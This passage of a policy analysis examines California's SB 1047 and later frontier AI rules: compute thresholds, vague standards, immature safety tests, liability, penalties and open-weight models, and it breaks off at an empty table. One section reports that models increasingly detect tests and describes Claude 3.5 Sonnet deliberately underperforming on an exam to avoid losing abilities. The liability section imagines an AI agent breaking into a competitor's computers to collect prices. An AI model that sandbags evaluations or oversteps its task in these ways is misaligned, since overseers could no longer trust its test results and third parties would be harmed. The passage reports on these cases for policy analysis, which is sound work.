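Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, rejected both sides of the 2024 argument and proposed applying the law to large AI developers as companies, whatever model they were training. A company would come under the law if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They expected frontier AI to involve only five to ten American companies.

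Their main criticism of SB 1047 was that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length to improve its answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. Because such models give better answers when they reason for longer, their abilities depend partly on computing done after training.

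Training compute is also hard to define. Developers now use models to generate training data for other models, and it is unclear whether that computing should count. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate data for it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 covers the model only if the data generation counts. Two states could decide this differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the accounting that kept them below the threshold.

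Staff for California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had foreseen part of this problem. They noted that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once far larger ones existed. Their solution was to let regulators update the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted this would be enough, because a threshold based on training compute would still become less informative as more progress came from other methods.

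Regulating the company would have some practical advantages in the grid example. The developer would have duties even if its most dangerous model had been cheap to train, and those duties could include guarding research secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders. But spending is also a rough guide, because a company below the spending threshold might build a dangerous model with efficient methods, and a company above it might build only harmless ones.

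This proposal does not support the Chamber's original objection either. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted rules that could apply before anyone had deployed a model, partly so that government could learn about the risks early. Those rules would almost certainly have covered Google and Meta. California moved some way in this direction in 2025 with SB 53, which kept a threshold of 10^26 operations but reserved its heaviest duties for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

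### What has happened since

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic based this decision on what the model could do, before any particular application was at issue. SB 1047 would have required developers to make this kind of judgment, while a law on uses would not have required anyone to make it.

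The episode also weakens the claim that such dangers were purely theoretical, though it does not settle how large they are. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's response also took account of users. It first chose who could have the model, then in June publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Deployment did affect the risk, as the Chamber's coalition had argued, but Anthropic knew which safeguards to add only because it had examined the model first.

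Governments have since intervened before release too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria, and that three states had passed laws on frontier safety. The federal practice shows a risk of such intervention that the 2024 debate mostly overlooked. Without published criteria, developers cannot tell what they must do to satisfy the government. SB 1047 would at least have set out developers' duties in statute and let them propose their own tests.

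*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found broad agreement on how to govern frontier AI. Most of the frameworks include safety plans, public disclosure, and steps to assess and reduce risk. They differ more on whether to govern models, uses or companies, so that question remains open.

Google's 2026 plan would leave less capable systems in wide use to existing law and create a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization for the most advanced models. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press, industry would fund the organization, a federal agency would supervise it, and it would oversee audits of frontier models before their release. The approach to less capable systems is close to what the trade associations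 wanted in 2024. But Google now accepts oversight of frontier models before anyone uses them, although it wants this oversight to come from an industry-funded national body rather than from California.

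## Were the bill's safety standards too vague to follow?

SB 1047 relied on developers' own tests and on general legal terms such as "reasonable" to determine whether a model was safe enough to release. Meta objected mainly to the tests. In his June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner, Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for.

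People who called the bill vague could mean that its wording was too unclear for a company's lawyers to tell what the state wanted, or that scientists did not yet have tests good enough to satisfy it, however clear the wording. Drafters can fix unclear wording within a legislative session, but better tests take years of research. Sherman's words fit the complaint about testing much better.

Google's reported objections do not include vagueness, but others raised it. According to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), more than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech".

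Trade associations, including TechNet, made the most detailed case that the standards were too vague. In a letter of 8 May, published by SIIA (2024), they went through the April text term by term. By 20 June, five days before Sherman wrote, lawmakers had changed most of the wording the associations criticised.

| Wording in April | The associations' objection | Text after the June amendments |
|---|---|---|
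| Models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations | Nobody could tell which models this meant | Thresholds for computing and cost only |
| A model that might "come close" to a hazardous capability | No indication of how close was too close | Phrase removed |
| A "reasonable margin for safety" | No indication of how large | Phrase removed |
| A duty to incorporate all applicable guidance, including "industry best practices" | The industry had not yet settled on any | A duty to consider guidance from standards bodies |
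| "Unsafe" behaviour by a model acting on its own, as a reportable incident | No definition of "unsafe" | Behaviour that demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm |

### What the remaining phrases meant

Three broad phrases remained in the bill after the June amendments. The first was "reasonable assurance", the standard that a developer's safety protocol had to meet. The bill specified only that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", and left unclear how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe.

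The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which opposed the bill, claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. That contradicts the bill's definition of reasonable assurance. But even commentators who corrected such exaggerations disagreed about how much the phrase required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said that reasonable assurance probably demanded more than reasonable care, the negligence standard that replaced it in August, and had less case law behind it. *SB 1047*, an article in the newsletter Accountable AI, treated the two standards as functionally the same. This disagreement gave the companies some reason to call the phrase unclear.

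"Unreasonable risk" mattered more, because a developer could not release a model that posed one, and the bill did not define the term. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Wiener what an unreasonable risk was and who would decide (Piper, 2024). He did not define it either, but said developers had to test their models and try to reduce any catastrophic risk they found, though they did not have to eliminate it. He added that a court hearing an ordinary lawsuit over a model would probably already ask whether the developer had acted reasonably.

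American judges have long experience deciding which precautions are reasonable. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea behind negligence as a rough formula, under which it is unreasonable to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and the harm would cost $500 million. If the safeguard cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and a developer that skips it acts unreasonably. If it cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of only $500,000, and the developer can reasonably skip it.

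The legal idea is the same in both cases, but the developer lacks a test that can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Wiener's answer therefore deals fairly well with the complaint about wording but barely addresses the one about testing. Courts seldom do the calculation explicitly, and for the worst harms the exact risk may not matter. If the loss would be $50 billion, even a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $50 million, far more than the safeguard costs.

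Negligence cases also usually follow an accident, when a court can look at what went wrong. SB 1047 would have required developers to make the same judgment before release, with no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to help by issuing guidance and drafting model jury instructions. The June text also reserved the harshest court orders, such as deleting a model, for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

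The last phrase, "comparable severity", described the catch-all category at the end of the list of critical harms, after weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models. Suppose a model writes faulty software that stops a payments network, and businesses lose $600 million. The loss exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks, but there was no attack and the model did nothing that would be a crime. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, so this accident would probably fall outside the definition, but a cautious lawyer could not have promised that. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt by deleting the category.

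In an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener asked the two investment firms to point out any unclear language and suggest alternatives, and wrote that neither had yet sent him a detailed proposal. Y Combinator had claimed that the bill might apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million ruled this out. His argument was the stronger one, since a company generally knows whether it has spent $100 million on a training run.

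By late August, the trade associations opposed the bill however it was worded. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it.

### How the limited duty exemption worked

The limited duty exemption, which the Assembly removed in June, depended heavily on a developer's ability to predict what a model could do. In the 5 June text it worked as follows:

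1. Before training, the developer could judge whether the planned model would lack hazardous capabilities and stay well short of having any, even after other people modified it. One way was to show that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable overall, than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities or already had an exemption.
2. If the model qualified, the developer explained why in a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
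3. If it did not qualify, the developer could still train it after putting all the bill's safeguards in place.
4. Once training was complete, the developer tested the model and could claim the exemption on the basis of the results.
5. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could avoid a violation by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopping use of the model until it complied.

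When the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, it overlooked the third and fourth steps, which let a developer train a model under safeguards and seek the exemption afterwards.

The complaint was still partly sound. A company planning to be the first to exceed the bill's computing threshold would have expected its model to outperform older ones, so it could not have used the comparison in the first step. It would have had to pay for the security measures, the shutdown capability and the written protocol before it could find out that the model was harmless. Later, once one large model had passed its tests, a company planning a model of no greater ability could have cited it to claim the exemption in advance. This would have most helped companies behind the frontier, whereas Google and Meta were trying to be at the frontier.

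Opponents had spent months attacking the exemption, which was voluntary and could only take duties away. Removing it ended the argument over the catch-22 but made the bill stricter.

Developers also still had to predict, before training, which tests and results would provide reasonable assurance, and name them in the protocol. The protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Developers thus had to supply the precision that their trade associations said the bill lacked, and the Attorney General could later argue that the standards they had set were too low.

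### Could anyone have done the tests?

Meta's complaint about testing had support from outside the industry. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations needed to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. Lofgren still favoured regulating AI, and she liked the bill's whistleblower rules and its plan for a public computing cluster.

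She was less accurate in writing that the bill required companies to adhere to guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. The 5 June draft required developers to implement such guidance, but after the June amendments they only had to consider it.

Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* pointed out that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. He argued that the bill's references to NIST and industry practice would let its requirements develop with the science, and that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. This is a good reply to the claim that developers had no guidance. But the NIST draft recommended practices, such as estimating a model's capabilities before building it, without setting a score above which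 a model was too dangerous to release.

The August amendments did not end the dispute over vagueness either. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August that the new text was clearer and more flexible. They still opposed the bill, partly because AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and researchers disagreed even about its definitions. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), asked for a veto in a letter of 30 August. They agreed that the science of measurement was immature and wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop the standards.

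Some of the best evidence for Meta's position came from the committee that called the bill's requirements "not onerous". Under the bill, a developer remained responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing needed to reach the main threshold. The committee's staff compared this with GPT-4, which, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process). OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the amount reportedly used to train GPT-4.

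A developer would therefore have had to assess a model against a huge range of possible modifications, and a tiny amount of new data might be enough to alter it. The committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Their remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, which would have left developers with the problem until then.

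Ordinary testing has a similar weakness. A model may fail a task for one tester and succeed for another who words the request better or gives the model extra tools. Brookings, which defended the bill against misrepresentation, conceded that it is hard to bring out everything a frontier language model can do and that good practice was still developing.

Even so, Sherman's statement that there were no benchmarks was too strong. Meta itself had published CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risks, in December 2023, and a second version in April 2024 alongside Llama 3. Other researchers had released WMDP, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. But there was no agreement on which results would make a model too dangerous to release, so Sherman was right if that is what he meant.

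Immature tests do not have to lead to Meta's conclusion. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI started from the same premise, that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems. It argued that developers should face consequences if their systems cause a catastrophe, whether or not the Attorney General can prove that their safety plan fell short of reasonable assurance. Such a rule would avoid the need to define an adequate test in advance, but Meta probably would not have preferred it, because developers would be responsible for whatever their tests missed.

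### What Google and Meta had already promised

By then, both companies had promised to do much of what the bill required. In July 2023, they were among the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments to the White House, including a commitment to test models for biological and cyber risks before release. On 21 May 2024, a month before Sherman's letter, Google and Meta joined 14 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

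The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would test whether a model had reached those thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

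Wiener relied heavily on such promises. His letter to the investment firms said the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law, so that companies would keep them despite changes of leadership and competitive pressure. His office later made the same argument for SB 53, in a release published by the California State Senate that named Meta and Google among the companies that had committed to safety testing.

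The Seoul commitments gave Meta nine months to write its framework, and no state official could sue the company if its thresholds proved too lax. Meta's June 2024 complaint was consistent with those commitments if it believed that testing was good enough to guide a company's decisions but too uncertain to support a lawsuit.

Events soon showed how weak a voluntary promise can be. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

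### The thresholds the companies chose

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. At one such level, a model gives attackers with limited resources significant help in developing a weapon capable of mass casualties. Google runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. The September 2025 version added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control.

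Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and works back to the steps an attacker would need to take. If a model would significantly help an attacker but not enough to carry out the whole plan, Meta classes the risk as high and does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the plan and Meta cannot prevent this, Meta classes the risk as critical and stops development. The word "uniquely" sets a demanding threshold, because a model might not meet it if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

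Neither framework is noticeably more precise than SB 1047. "Significant" help is as open to argument as "unreasonable" risk, and both companies chose such words after taking the time and doing the research they had said were necessary. The European Union's code of practice, which Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, also leaves developers to define much of what counts as acceptable risk. This weakens the complaint about the bill's wording, because experts writing without a legislature's deadline have not found much more precise terms.

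Google's own results show how hard the thresholds are to apply. In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on difficult problems. Google reported in the model card that Deep Think had set off the early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with additional safeguards as a precaution.

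### Models that recognise a test

Models have become better at detecting when someone is testing them, a newer difficulty that received little attention in the debate over SB 1047. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

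Safety tests are less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested. In 2024, Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic exam after letting it read a document about the consequences. According to the document, the developer would remove some of the model's abilities if it scored well. The model deliberately got answers wrong, although its instructions asked it to do its best. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

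Such behaviour makes some test results less reliable than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability to do so, even if it detected the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or it may have deliberately underperformed. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, but SB 1047 required developers to name tests that would provide reasonable assurance of safety. Meta's objection on this point is stronger now than in 2024, even though many more tests exist.

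Developers can respond to an uncertain test result by adding safeguards, as Google did with Deep Think. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have allowed this, since both safeguards and test results counted towards reasonable assurance. But the approach works best for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. People who download an open-weight model can train many of its safeguards away, so a developer that released models as Meta released Llama would have depended much more on accurate tests.

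## Would developers have been liable for what other people did?

Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for harm that other people did with its model only if the Attorney General proved that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. But several of those rules concerned what other people might do with a model, so someone else's crime could have led to a lawsuit against the developer.

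In his letter for Meta, Rob Sherman argued that the bill would in effect make developers liable for situations they could not prevent. The parts of Google's letter that reporters quoted or summarised do not mention liability, but the companies' trade associations did object to it. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers risked liability for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use" of their models by others. The Chamber thought that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

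In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California made a similar argument in a letter to Newsom, which Platformer quotes. They said lawmakers could not reasonably ask a company to fully control its customers' behaviour, and warned that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without intruding on users' privacy. The privacy warning was fair, since a developer that watches for hackers has to look at what its customers type. But the bill required reasonable safeguards, which is much less than full control.

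Congress settled a similar dispute about websites in the 1990s. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies, in most cases, from liability for what their users post. Platformer wrote that technology companies would love the same protection for AI, but that SB 1047 took the opposite approach.

### What the Attorney General could have asked for

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer under the June text. To file a case, the office needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating the bill. To win, it would have had to prove the violation, which in an ordinary civil case means showing that it is more likely than not. The court could then have ordered:

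- an injunction or restraining order, including an order to delete the model and its weights;
- a full shutdown;
- damages for the people harmed;
- a civil penalty, payable to the state.

According to the committee's analysis, the bill allowed injunctions, deletion, shutdown and damages only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That limit does not appear to have applied to civil penalties. Platformer reported that in August lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, which suggests that the June text allowed such suits. A developer that skipped its safety tests could therefore have owed a penalty even if nobody had yet misused the model.

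If several defendants were liable, the bill would have made each of them responsible for the full amount. It also would have required courts to look past a company's legal structure in some cases, such as when affiliated companies had organized themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. A large company could not have escaped liability by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no assets.

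These provisions were still provisional. Wiener had promised the committee that he would rework the enforcement scheme with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

### How large the penalties could have been

The maximum penalty was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one.

| Development cost, excluding labour | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
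|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

Leaving out labour significantly lowered the maximum penalty, because AI researchers are expensive. A company that spent $100 million on computing and $60 million on staff would have faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation. The maximum would have been $16 million if the 10% cap had also counted staff costs.

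The bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been above $10 million. The June text set no minimum cost for models made by fine-tuning. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the smallest fine-tune that counted as a new covered model would have cost $30 million. If a court had counted only the cost of the fine-tuning, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $3 million.

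The total also depended on how courts counted violations. Suppose a developer skipped a required test, released the model anyway and then failed to report an incident. If a court treated these as three successive violations involving a $100 million model, the maximum would be $10 million plus two penalties of $30 million each, or $70 million.

Even $10 million was a modest sum for Google or Meta. Meta's 2023 revenue was about $135 billion, or more than $10 million an hour. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would have been about $4 billion. Damages were the larger risk under SB 1047, because they depended on the harm rather than the model's cost.

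### Strict liability, negligence and breach of a statute

People arguing about "liability" in 2024 often confused three legal rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. A legislature can also impose specific duties, such as requiring factories to have fire exits, and penalise companies that break them even if nobody gets hurt.

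Some of SB 1047's statutory duties were fixed requirements, such as reporting a safety incident within 72 hours. The more important ones borrowed the language of negligence, requiring developers to take "reasonable" safeguards and avoid "unreasonable" risks. The duty to block "any" harmful use that the Chamber's coalition described would have been close to strict liability, which the bill did not impose.

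The rule against releasing a dangerous model came closest to what the coalition feared. It prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, and did not say that the developer had to know of the risk. A developer could have tested its model well and still released it with a dangerous ability that no test at the time could have revealed. That developer would have broken the law if a court judged the risk by what came to light later, but not if the court judged it by what a competent developer could have known at the time.

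Courts would probably have chosen the first reading. The bill told the Frontier Model Division to draft model instructions for juries, and the committee's analysis lists what it had to consider in writing them:

- how rigorous and detailed the developer's safety protocol was, and how it compared with those of similar developers;
- the quality of its safeguards and tests;
- whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and whether doing so fully might have avoided the harm;
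- how carefully it had investigated the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed.

Every item on this list concerns the developer's conduct, and the last one would have protected a company that missed a risk nobody could have found at the time. But the judges who approve California's standard jury instructions were free to reject the Division's draft. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt by stating in the release rule that it covered only risks a developer knew of or should have discovered.

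### A cyberattack that costs $500 million

Suppose someone uses a covered model to break into the control systems of several water utilities and causes $500 million in damage, just enough to count as a critical harm. The developer had no contact with the attacker and did not want the attack to happen.

The Attorney General would first have had to connect the attack to the model. The bill excluded harm from information the public could already get elsewhere, so if the model had only repeated published instructions for the break-in, the attack would not have counted. Committee staff were uneasy that this exclusion gave advanced AI some of the protection Section 230 gives websites. If the model had found the weaknesses itself or written new attack software, the exclusion would not have helped the developer.

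Now suppose the developer had named its cybersecurity tests in advance, hired outside experts to try to defeat the model's safeguards, fixed the problems they found and kept records of it all, but the attacker succeeded with a method that neither the developer nor the experts had thought of. The $500 million loss would not have proved a violation. The Attorney General would have had to show that the tests or safeguards were worse than a reasonable developer's, or that the risk at release was unreasonable. Records of thorough testing, at least as good as those of comparable companies, would have made both very hard to show.

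A careless developer would have been in a much weaker position. If its protocol promised cybersecurity tests and its engineers never ran them, the Attorney General could have used the company's own documents to prove the violation and asked for a penalty of up to $10 million on a $100 million model. To recover the $500 million for the victims, the Attorney General would probably also have had to show that running the tests would have made a difference. If a proper test would have revealed that the model could break into such systems, and a standard safeguard would have stopped the attack, the case for damages would have been strong. If the attack would have succeeded anyway, the developer might have owed only the penalty.

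Sherman's description fits neither company well. The careful developer could not have prevented the attack but would probably have won, while the careless one could have prevented it or at least made it less likely. His point is stronger when a developer did a good deal of testing and experts disagree about whether it was enough. Even a company that expected to win might have spent years in court, with its model at risk of deletion.

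### What California law already allowed

When Wiener said that people could already sue developers, he was referring to ordinary negligence. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It has no exception for AI companies and applies to models of any size.

A company can already be liable for what other people do. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station should have foreseen that its contest would lead young listeners to drive recklessly.

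A cyberattack is a harder case than a road race because the attacker deliberately commits a crime. A careless company can still be liable, particularly if the risk of such a crime was what made its conduct careless. But California's courts had not decided how far this reasoning applied to the developer of a general-purpose model.

| | Negligence law | SB 1047 in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | The people harmed | The Attorney General |
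| Which developers | All | Those with covered models |
| What they had to prove | Carelessness that caused the harm | Violation of a duty in the bill |
| Before any harm | Lawsuits rarely possible | Penalties, and orders against an imminent threat |
| Main remedy | Damages | Damages, penalties, shutdown or deletion |

The bill left these existing rights in place. The committee's analysis describes the bill's duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer could have faced suits from both the Attorney General and victims. The bill might also have made victims' suits easier to win. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and this caused someone the statute was meant to protect the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. A water utility could have argued that its case met this test.

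SB 1047 might also have made developers liable for losses that negligence law does not cover. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses with purely financial losses could not recover them from the gas company by suing for negligence. A restaurant that closed for a week because a cyberattack cut off its water might have had the same problem. The bill would have let the Attorney General seek damages for "persons aggrieved", a phrase broad enough that a court might have included the restaurant.

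Developers had some reason to expect more lawsuits and larger awards if the bill passed. But they could already be sued over other people's misuse, and their basic defence, that they had taken reasonable care, would have been much the same.

### Could developers have gone to prison?

The claim that developers could go to prison if someone misused their models came from start-up investors, chiefly those at Y Combinator. Platformer reports that AI companies also warned loudly that start-up founders would end up in jail. Google and Meta do not appear to have made this claim in their own letters. The Chamber's coalition wrote more cautiously of "potential criminal liability".

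The coalition's phrase was accurate, because the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means willfully stating something important that one knows to be false, and it carries a sentence of up to four years in custody. A chief technology officer who certified that the company had tested a model for cyberattack risks, knowing that it had not, would have committed a crime even if nobody ever misused the model. If the company had run the tests honestly and they had missed something, the certification would not have been perjury, even if someone later used the model in an attack.

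Few start-up founders would have had to sign such a certificate, since very few start-ups could afford to train a covered model.

Executives still had some reason to worry. The annual certificate required judgments about the future, such as the chance that the safety protocol would fail. California's perjury law also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true like one the speaker knows to be false, although prosecutors must still prove willfulness. An executive could have reduced the risk by acknowledging what the company did not know. The June amendments encouraged this by requiring the signing officer to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, which documents they had read and which outside parties they had relied on.

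Wiener was therefore right to reject the claim that developers could go to prison for other people's misuse. It would have been correct to say that executives risked prosecution for lying to the state, but that would have alarmed far fewer founders. Lawmakers removed the penalty of perjury in August.

### Liability proposals in 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed liability rules, and the newer proposals focus particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and can cause harm that no user asked for. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and the businesses that deploy AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability. Stan's *Senate AI bill would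 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators in September also wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm is close to negligence, so it would give the careful developer in the cyberattack case a defence similar to the one under SB 1047.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. SB 1047 did not give victims that right to sue.

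The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two other federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft followed an outline that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published on 19 November. The outline includes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models and freedom for states to pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

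Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers to get them. The user did not ask it to commit a crime, so the Chamber's proposal to hold the malicious user responsible would leave the competitor with nobody to blame. The developer trained the agent and is well placed to make it safer. Jacobs was referring to this kind of behaviour when she said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

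In the stranger's attack on the water utilities, by contrast, the model does what its user wants. Whether the SAFE AI Act would apply depends on whose intentions count. If an action is "unintended" whenever the developer did not want it, the rule would cover deliberate misuse, and Meta's old objection would apply in full. If the term refers only to actions that no person wanted, the rule would not cover the attack. It also matters whether careful testing would be a defence. If it would not, the rule would impose strict liability for a particular kind of harm, which is more than SB 1047 imposed.

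Some campaigners want strict liability for frontier developers more generally. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which organised the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful models, published a model state law. It would let victims sue developers, individually or in class actions, for up to six years after discovering their injury, and would void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's losses. A separate model law (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. The exception would matter most for open-weight models, whose developers would have had some responsibility for altered copies under SB 1047.

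Under the strict liability proposal, the careful developer in the cyberattack case could have to pay the $500 million. Supporters of the proposal argue that this would give companies a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. It would also spare courts from deciding how much testing was enough. A developer that had to pay for every harm would have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator or judge knew about.

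The threat of damages deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Google or Meta could survive a $500 million judgment, while a smaller company might go bankrupt and leave most of its victims with nothing. In a catastrophe that cost $500 billion, even the largest companies might be unable to pay in full. The threat is therefore weakest for the worst harms, which is a reason to require tests and safeguards before release, whatever liability rule applies afterwards.

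## Would the bill have discouraged open-weight models?

SB 1047 would probably have made companies more reluctant to publish the weights of their largest models, though it would not have prohibited them from doing so. This objection came mainly from Meta, which argued that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for copies they could not control, and that start-ups would lose the free models they built on.

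Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. But Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out in July 2024 that fine-tuning could easily remove these refusals, and that Meta probably had no way to prevent this. The dispute was about what the bill would have required of Meta as a result.

### Who was responsible for an altered copy

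Under the June text, the company that trained a covered model remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless someone else used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, in which case they took over the duties. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the bill's main threshold, that was 30% of the computing used in the original training.

The 5 June draft had set this limit at 25% of the computing used to train the original. Replacing it with a fixed number made little difference near the main threshold but would have helped developers of larger models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, responsibility would have passed at 3% of the original computing instead of 25%.

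Even so, the original developer remained responsible for a very wide range of changes. The table applies the figures from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's GPT-4 comparison to a model at the bill's threshold. It assumes that computing grows in proportion to the number of tokens and costs $1 per 10^18 operations.

| | Tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
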